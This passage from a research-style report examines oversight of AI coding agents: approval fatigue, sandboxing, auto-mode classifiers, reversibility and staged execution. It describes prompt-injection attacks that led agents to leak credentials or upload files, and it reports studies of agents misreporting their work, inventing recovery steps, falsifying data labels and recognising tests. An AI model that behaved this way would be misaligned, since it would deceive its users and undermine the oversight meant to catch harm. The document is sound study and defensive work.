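A reviewer who relies on a mediator instead of the agent has to trust the mediator, but its defenders can reply that the mediator is easier to trust. Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of code, which another programmer could read in an afternoon, and it applies the same rules every time. Weng could also measure how often it fails before anyone relied on it. An earlier version let no attacks through in Weng's own test set but missed common forms of misuse, and the independent catalogue revealed such failures.

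This advantage shrinks as the outside system does more interpretation. A list of raw events requires little trust but is slow to read, while a sentence about the consequences is easier to use but may be wrong because software has to produce it. In a separate test without participants, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would have had no warning about the rest. Weng's mediator treats locally built programs as trusted without examining every third-party component, so it could miss the malicious one in the `cargo build` example. To limit this risk, Hossain and colleagues link each statement in their prompt to the events behind it, which the reviewer can open.

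Where the mediator runs and who makes it also matter. Josang and Alfayyadh's warning about ordinary computers applies to approval prompts too. Weng considers the trusted path weakest in a terminal on a shared machine and strongest on a separate channel, such as another device. A mediator outside the agent may still come from the company that sells the agent. Anthropic, for example, makes both Claude and the harness that displays Claude Code's prompts. A harness log can reveal a mistake by the model, but a customer in a dispute with the vendor may want a record from someone else.

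Outside records also create risks for the people who use agents. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents act for people in many parts of life, information about the agents becomes information about those people. Governments or companies could use this information for surveillance more easily than they could monitor human activity, because so much of it passes through the companies that run the agents. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, and giving each party the least access it needs. They also note that a company can check an agent's actions as they happen without storing a log. This protects users' privacy but leaves investigators with less to examine if something goes wrong.

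## The case for fewer human reviews and reversible actions

The film editor's agent might ask for approval forty times in an afternoon, mostly for harmless commands. By the time it asks to delete the footage, the editor may be clicking "allow" without reading, and then it hardly matters who wrote the prompt. People who hold the third view would therefore put less effort into improving prompts and more into limiting what agents can reach and making their actions reversible.

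### What the 93% figure shows

Supporters of this view often cite Anthropic's finding, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August 2026.

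An approval rate doesn't measure attention, however. If 97 of every 100 commands were harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97%. The important number is how many approved commands users would have refused if they had read them properly, and neither figure measures that. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object to some requests. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

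An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence of fatigue. In coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But even early on, they missed about five in six, which suggests that fewer prompts alone would not make reviewers reliable.

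People may also turn prompts off because of how many they get. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents they studied, and uninformative prompts to 31. Some of the users involved had turned prompts off because they would otherwise have faced hundreds per session.

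Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how fatigue affects the best number of prompts. In the model, a program scores each action for risk, and either lets it run or asks a person. The person is perfectly reliable up to a certain capacity and then gets worse:

```
reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − capacity))
```

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is catching only half of the dangerous actions by the 50th request, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, asking the reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. Turan says this follows from the assumed curve and is not a finding about real people.

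An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

### What developers say they approve

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They asked how often respondents approved seven types of agent action without close review. For at least one type, 64% did so often. For individual types, the share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools.

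Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful than other developers about approving an agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers point out that a code reviewer has a finished diff to return to, while someone at an approval prompt must predict effects that may never appear in the code.

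Awareness of the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs were an exception. They were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people are more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely. If the researchers are right, the finding supports giving people better evidence more than it supports asking them for fewer reviews.

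The survey also asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 coded answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% asked for agents to show what they do and why, 34% asked for permissions and other limits on agents, and 19% asked for mistakes to be reversible. At least one of the last three appeared in 59% of answers. Reversibility was the least common, so these developers don't seem to think that being able to undo an agent's actions replaces being able to see them.

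These findings are self-reported, and developers may have misremembered, made themselves look more careful, or understood "close review" differently. Approving a familiar, low-risk command at a glance can also be sensible, and the researchers treat it as a habit, not a mistake. They didn't ask which actions people had already allowed through standing rules. The sample came mainly from LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, and strict screening reduced 583 submissions to 203. The survey shows that quick approval is common among these developers, but it doesn't show how much harm this causes.

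### Watching instead of approving

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

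Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving steps to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. But many interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified these reasons. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more input.

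Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to growing trust, but notes that the default settings at the time required manual approval, so some users may have needed time to change them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect tiredness or habit more than trust.

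Watching also works only if the user notices the problem in time. The film editor's command could delete 214 files before anyone pressed the stop key. Anthropic calls this kind of supervision fallible in *How we contain Claude across products*, and expects it to work less well as people run several agents at once.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Anthropic's alternative to supervision is containment, or restricting what the agent can do. Claude Code has a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, in which the agent can read files and write inside its workspace but has no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% because the agent can work there largely without asking.

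Such limits work even when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste into Claude Code a prompt containing a hidden request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A check against the user's instructions would have found nothing wrong, because the request was in those instructions. Blocking the outgoing traffic or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak.

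Containment works best for protecting things the agent doesn't need to change to do its task. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, is meant for people who can't be expected to judge a `find` command. It can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting. In that mode, the agent couldn't delete the film editor's footage, so no prompt would be needed to protect it, but the agent also couldn't do what the editor asked.

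Isolation can also fail. Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to function. An attacker could plant a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key, and the agent would upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic has since fixed this. Stronger isolation can also weaken a company's independent record of what an agent did. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which it ran. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

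### How auto mode decides

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, with a classifier reviewing actions instead of the user.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately, and so do actions that the user's narrower standing rules allow. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them through version control. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier.

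The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's messages, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and the results its tools return. In the film editor's case, the classifier would receive "free up some space" and the exact `find` command, but not "Clean up old files to free disk space".

Anthropic withholds the agent's text so that it cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It withholds tool results because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Including the agent's text and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, which are meant to help but go beyond what the user authorised. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things people had plainly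 asked for.

Anthropic thus applies the second view's main rule, that the party under review shouldn't write the evidence, to a reviewer that is a model. A drawback is that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is set to block uncertain cases. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same evidence again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.

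| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most needless interruptions but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the rate is uncertain. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

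In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user might say "Clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what people would do otherwise. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully. In Anthropic's experiment on its own product, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers blocked 13.6%.

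### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Another way to reduce prompts is to ask only about actions that would be hard to repair. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while the operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. For the film editor, listing the folder might belong in the first tier, moving old exports to the trash in the second, and permanent deletion in the third.

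Few actions may need the third tier. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API were irreversible. A system that requested approval only for those would send a person about eight requests per 1,000 actions. But Claude labeled the calls individually, often without knowing what the customer's wider system did. Also, nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to undo.

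Whether an action is reversible also depends on the circumstances. The editor could recover from `find -delete` if a current backup existed, but none does. A system that assigns tiers by tool or command name would put the command in the same tier either way. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a classifier that sorts tools by what they can do, such as deleting or spending money. It agreed with people on the main category for 90% of 100 tools, many of them deliberately difficult. However, the classifier reads descriptions supplied by the tools' makers, which no central authority checks, so a malicious maker could describe a harmful tool as harmless.

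Software can make more actions reversible by saving the old state first. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes this one of four principles for agent design. The system records what a destructive action is about to change so that it can restore it. These records take up storage. In the film editor's case, deleting the 61 GB frees no space as long as a copy stays on the same disk.

A rollback can only restore what the system controls. Once an agent sends an email, a copy exists on someone else's server, and the recipient may already have read it. Changing a leaked password stops further use but doesn't recover anything an intruder has already copied. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs commands in a sandbox and rolls back those an approver rejects. Because a rollback can't retrieve data that has left the sandbox, the system disables outgoing network access.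 Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

A reversible mistake becomes permanent if nobody notices it before the saved copy expires. The film editor might not look for the harbour footage for months. The user also has to know that recovery is possible, and the agent on Replit wrongly said it wasn't. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the permission prompt whether the user could recover from an action. Someone would have to check that claim too, preferably by confirming that a usable backup exists instead of asking the agent.

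### The reviews that remain

If a system asks for approval only when an action can't be undone, each answer matters more. The editor might get one prompt all day and still approve the deletion because the prompt doesn't mention the raw footage. AWS wants such requests to include an assessment of the action's impact. Somebody has to write that assessment, so the first two views' disagreement over who should produce the evidence still applies to these prompts.

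Fewer prompts also don't guarantee better decisions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved each action separately. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. The share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group that set rules. That group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and a person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The two designs differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer prompts caused the worse decisions. It also gives no evidence that people examine requests more closely when they receive fewer of them.

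*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes keeping reviewers engaged instead of asking them to review less often. Its suggestions include adding friction when people view an agent's output, monitoring for careless approvals, and rotating people between tasks. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. A company could organise this for a team of reviewers, but the film editor works alone and has a reason to approve because he or she wants the disk space.

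Automatic approvers also need good evidence. Since launching auto mode, Anthropic has given its classifier more information. The classifier now gets the project's current state from git before a command that could discard unsaved programming work. It also gets information about whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent publishes code there. Anthropic made these changes and added new rules on handling data after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

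This additional evidence describes the agent's surroundings and doesn't depend on the agent's account. But a model that reads only the command can miss hidden effects, just as a person reading `cargo build` can. Wu, Chen and colleagues point out that `make clean` can delete temporary build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show.

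## How much of an agent's work its own report reveals

The argument for letting agents explain themselves depends on how good their explanations usually are. An agent's report can leave out something the reader needed to know, be mistaken, or mislead, meaning that the agent had the correct information and wrote something else. Several studies from 2026 compare what agents reported with what they did. Their headline figures range from 1.7% to 91%, mostly because the studies count different things.

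### Counting what a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions recorded while developers worked on their own projects. It contains 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. To compare plans, logs and final messages, they had a language model split the plans and messages into steps and claims. They then used fixed rules to sort these and the tool calls into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

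Next, they matched each claim to at most one action in the log. If a claim named a file or command, a rule searched the log for it, and a language model tried to place most of the other claims. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

```
omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)
```

Suppose the film editor's agent made ten tool calls. It checked the free disk space, measured six folders, listed the old files in `~/video`, deleted them, and checked the free space again. It then reported: "I deleted old files from `~/video`. You have 61 GB more free space." These claims cover two of the ten calls, the deletion and the final check, so omission is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

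If the agent had instead written "I checked your disk, measured `~/video` and listed its older files", omission would be only 0.7. But the editor would be much worse off, because this report doesn't mention the deletion. The formula gives every action the same weight, so a harmless omission counts as much as a serious one.

Across 5,115 sessions, average omission was 0.906, meaning that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Agents weren't necessarily hiding the rest, since a good summary leaves out failed searches and repeated readings of the same file. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a report covering every action would be as long as the log.

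Their method also leaves little room for a higher score. Each claim counts for at most one action, so a typical report of four claims could cover at most about 7% of a typical log of 59 actions. "I updated all twelve test files" would count as one action, although it tells the reader about twelve.

The study also compared the last message of each session with every action in it. Developers often make several requests in one session, and the last message may cover only the last request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of five user messages per Claude Code session in a larger collection that includes sessions from SWE-chat. A developer who read each answer as it arrived would have learned more than the omission figure suggests.

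Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, without guessing at others. They then scored the list against the real log, penalising both missing and invented actions. The average score was 0.20 out of 1, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. The scoring compared only types of action, so the model got credit for working out that the agent had edited three files, whether or not it identified which ones.

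Agents' reports left out about as much when the work went well as when it didn't. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A reviewer therefore can't judge whether the code is sound by how much the report includes.

### When the agent departs from its plan

An agent that abandons its plan might still describe the work as if it had followed the plan. To test this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used two further measures, which in simplified form are:

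```
divergence = 1 − (planned steps found in the log, in order ÷ all planned steps)

drift = share of the report that fits the plan
        − share of the report that fits the log
```

For example, suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, change a program and run the tests, but stops before running the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. If the agent then reports that it completed all three steps, the whole report matches the plan but only two-thirds of it matches the log, so drift is also 1/3. Positive drift means that the report resembles the plan more than the work.

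Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. This was not a bad sign in itself, since departing from the plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. Plans often need to change once an agent has read the files.

Drift was positive, meaning the report resembled the plan more than the log, in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three. Median drift was zero, but drift rose with divergence, with a correlation of 0.55. Where agents had departed furthest from their plans, the reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

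Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so drift can't be positive. When an agent departs from its plan, the definitions don't force drift to be positive, so the result for those sessions is more informative. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say this result doesn't show intent, or that the reports are wrong about outcomes. The agent may use its plan as an outline for the summary.

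A report that closely matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed the plan. A reviewer could find out from the log, and needs it most when the agent has departed from the plan.

### Claims with nothing behind them

How much a report omits does not show whether its claims are true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check this, and it classified 35.3% of claims as unsupported, but they did not rely on that figure because the model agreed too poorly with hand coding.

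A person also checked 99 of the claims and agreed with the model on 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.185. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected seven that the person accepted. The true share of unsupported claims may therefore be higher than 35.3%, but the person's results don't give a better estimate, because the researchers sampled only claims that the fixed rules had failed to match and chose them to cover each of the model's possible verdicts.

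One agent reported creating a pull request, but its log showed only that it had inspected an automated test run and read some files. Another reported pushing its changes to the remote copy of the project, but its log contained no push.

Other claims could not be confirmed but may still have been true. Some agents gave totals such as "modified 39 files" when the log showed a handful of edits, but a single script can change 39 files and appear in the log as one command. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note, an agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described.

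Yang and colleagues found that 37% of reports contained a false or unsupported claim. This figure isn't comparable to the 35.3% because they counted reports, and a report with four claims has four chances to be wrong.

### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues studied the question through developers' reactions. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed almost half of the episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93% as genuine.

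In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its work. Typically it said that a feature worked, and the developer replied that it still failed. In other cases it said that tests, uploads or deployments had succeeded, and the next message showed that they had not. In over a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when a required file was visibly missing.

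That makes about 3,600 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, though some sessions had several. The count includes only false reports that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. It leaves out cases where the developer believed a false report or quietly fixed the problem in a code editor, so the real number in these sessions is probably higher. The developers had all chosen to make their sessions public, and people working on private company projects may have different experiences.

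Agents rarely corrected themselves without being prompted. Most episodes had no visible ending, but in the 1,504 that the chat showed being resolved, the agent fixed the problem before the developer objected in 3% and only after an objection in 91%. The developer took over in the rest.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share that involved misreporting grew. This doesn't show that false reports became more common, because other problems may have declined faster. Faulty code, for example, made up a smaller share of complaints over the same period. When the researchers separated sessions in code editors from those in terminals, the share involving misreporting rose in both groups, but neither increase was statistically significant.

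These results aren't fully independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's either, because 5,785 of the sessions came from SWE-chat.

### Descriptions beside the code

Gong and colleagues found a clear mismatch between the agent's description and its code in 1.7% of pull requests. The figure is low partly because they used a strict definition of a mismatch and counted partly wrong descriptions as accurate. A pull request description is also easier to get right than a session report, because it mainly describes the contents of a diff and doesn't need to cover everything the agent tried.

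The most common mistake differed between agents. Among the descriptions that the researchers judged partly or wholly wrong, 74.0% of those by GitHub Copilot claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, while 52.8% of those by Cursor left out significant changes. A reviewer would need to look for missing code in Copilot's work and for code that the description doesn't mention in Cursor's.

Some pull requests may describe changes that aren't in the code because the description started as a plan. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for signs of unfinished work, such as the label "[WIP]" (work in progress). Maintainers merged 3.4% of the Copilot pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code, compared with 59.4% of the rest of Copilot's pull requests. Across all agents, mismatches were still associated with lower acceptance after the researchers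 accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* used four measures of how similar descriptions of code changes are to the code itself, and agents scored higher than humans on average on all four. A reviewer who demands perfect descriptions from agents may be asking for more than human programmers provide.

### Reports after something has gone wrong

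Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of file misuse from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated an attack. For these 207, Zhong and colleagues recorded how the agent reacted, if the report included that information:

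| The agent's reaction | Share of reports with a known reaction |
|---|---|
| Carried on as if nothing had happened | 68% |
| Recognised the harm and apologised | 21% |
| Gave a false account | 11% |

The false accounts included invented test results and made-up steps for recovering lost files. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but a public complaint rarely contains enough information to rule out a mistake. Language models often make up an answer when they don't have one, and an agent that invents a recovery procedure may be doing the same.

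The 68% matters more to reviewers. If an agent doesn't notice that it has deleted the wrong files, its final message won't mention the loss, even if the agent is honest.

The editor can't use these percentages to estimate how often an agent will behave this way in ordinary use. People post about failures, so the collection has no count of the sessions that went well. They are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about an agent that deleted one file, admitted it and restored it, which probably makes bad reactions look more common than they are.

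The reports are also biased in the other direction, because someone who never notices the harm can't report it. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the affected user had noticed, 8% involved a user who remained unaware, and these reports came from security researchers. If an agent's false account convinced its user, the case would be missing from the collection.

### What AI companies report

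AI companies can run tests that don't depend on complaints. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes a test of false statements at the end of coding tasks. It covers claims that the model completed an action, had access to a tool, verified its work or was still working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. In another test, where the models needed a search tool that wasn't available, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

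OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and warns that the rates won't match ordinary use. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage dishonesty. Readers can therefore use the tests to compare two models, but not to estimate how many reports are false in ordinary use.

A third test is closer to normal work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had both models continue from there. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of the tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists overclaiming success as an example of minor misbehaviour, but these totals include other kinds, such as ignoring restrictions, so they aren't rates of false reports.

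Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, also reports progress. In Anthropic's automated tests, the model was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed an operator's instructions to state something it knew to be false. A user reading such an agent's report would also need to know what the operator told it to say.

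Both companies tested their own models, and models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research, which examined Astra for OpenAI, found references to being in a test in the model's reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### What an independent record would expose

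Suppose the film editor has an independent record that lists every deleted file. Here is how it would help with each kind of failure.

| Failure | What the agent reports | What the record shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out | "I deleted old files and freed 61 GB" | The agent deleted `harbour/raw/clip_0031.mov` | Whether the editor still needed the clip |
| Being mistaken | "I deleted only exports", after misreading the list of files | The same deletion | Why the report is wrong |
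| Misleading | "I deleted only exports", after recognising the raw footage | The same deletion | What the agent had recognised |

A record of the agent's actions is useful for finding those its report left out, as long as the reviewer looks. It is less useful for finding things the agent should have done but didn't, such as checking for a backup, because the reviewer has to think of them first.

It can also show that a statement about an action is false. To check a statement about an outcome, such as "the button now works," someone may still have to press the button.

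The record looks the same whether the agent was mistaken or misleading. The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to keep using the agent, though not to an editor who wants the footage back. A better list of the files might prevent a misreading, but it wouldn't stop an agent from misreporting a list it had read correctly.

The log sometimes helps separate the two. If a test failed and the agent then wrote that all tests passed, it had the correct information, but it may have lost track of one result among hundreds. Tang and colleagues' model couldn't identify a cause for nearly half of the inaccurate reports. The reasoning that a model writes before it acts could also help, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

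### Measuring how common each failure is

To find out how common these failures are, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary tasks, including ones nobody complained about. An independent system would record the tool calls, their results, and the files before and after. The researchers would then compare each report with the work done for that request, to avoid judging a long session by its last message.

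Before reading the report, one group would use the record to list what the user needed to know. The share of these facts missing from the report would be a better measure of omission than the share of all actions missing from it. Another group would mark each claim in the report as true, false or impossible to check. The researchers would publish how often the labellers agreed and, for each false claim, check whether the agent had received a result that contradicted it. If it hadn't, the claim was probably a mistake or a guess.

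If the agent had received such a result, experiments could help explain the false claim. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. Simple mistakes should not disappear so completely, although those instructions could also have made the model more careful.

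Sampling alone would not work for behaviour this rare. If agents misled users in ordinary sessions as often as Astra falsified labels in that test, a sample of 1,000 sessions would contain about two cases.

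## Whether diffs and dry runs show an action's real effects

A developer asks an agent to remove a project's build files (the compiler's temporary output) and compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu and colleagues compare what this command does in two workspaces. The program `make` takes its instructions from a file called the Makefile, and `make clean` runs whatever that file lists under the name `clean`. In simplified form, the two Makefiles contain:

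```
Workspace A               Workspace B
clean:                    clean:
    rm -rf src .git           rm -rf build
```

In workspace B, the command deletes only the `build` folder and then recreates it. In workspace A, it deletes the source code along with the project's git history, so the developer can't use git to recover the code. An approval prompt that shows the command would be identical in both cases.

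A careful reviewer could find the deletion here by opening the Makefile or by running `make -n`, which prints the commands that `make` would run. But a Makefile can also call a script that calls another script, or a compiled program that few people could read, and then `make -n` prints only the first call. The reliable way to find out what such a command does in a particular folder is to run it there and watch what happens.

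Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects. In each task, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same files, request and command, but with harmless tool code. A reviewer who sees only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart. One existing model that scores commands for risk blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe twins.

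### Running commands on staged files

YoloFS, the staging filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, lets an agent run a command before anyone knows what it will do. The agent's commands, and any scripts or compiled programs they start, all reach the disk through YoloFS. When a program opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store, and the program changes the copy. When a program deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as deleted. The agent sees the folder as if the changes had happened, while the real files stay as they were. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and only the user can commit or discard the changes.

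Because YoloFS covers the whole disk, it also shows changes that `git diff` misses, such as those to files outside the project or files the user has told git to ignore. Ignored files are often large or contain passwords.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what that command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still see what went wrong.

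Undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files separately. When a program tries to open a file that needs the user's permission, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user about that file. The user can answer once or set a rule that applies to every command that tries to reach the same path. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, because the user refines the rules during the run instead of writing them all in advance. In the earlier example of `cargo build` with a malicious component, YoloFS would ask the user about the SSH key rather than about an innocent-looking build command.

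The researchers tested Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the damage happened in ten, and in the other the agent asked the user before going ahead. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a program meant to check the code's style had deleted two files. The agent thought this unusual for a style checker and went back to the previous snapshot.

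In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But no people took part in the experiment, and a hurried user might accept the same explanation the agent did.

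On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or moving a file, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Users had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Codex also averaged 0.4, because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks only when a command needs to leave it. The count for YoloFS includes permission requests but not the final review of the staged changes, so it understates the work users would have to do.

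### Running a command before deciding on it

Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built, also runs commands before anyone approves them. Unlike YoloFS, it asks for a decision after every command, and the decision comes from an approver that is separate from the agent. Each command goes through five steps:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment that holds the agent's workspace.
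2. It runs the command once in that container, with the network switched off. A tracing program records the files the command reads and changes, the processes it starts and the connections it attempts. Caper holds back the command's output, so the agent can't see it yet.
3. Fixed code reduces this recording to a short effects report. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords or keys. It also notes which files a process had read before it produced output or tried to connect, and how much the report leaves out.
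4. The approver, a language model, reads the user's request, the session so far, the command and the effects report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the container as it now is and passes the output to the agent. It doesn't run the command again. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

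Holding back the output matters because it may contain a password. An agent that had already read the password could use it in a later step, whatever the approver decided.

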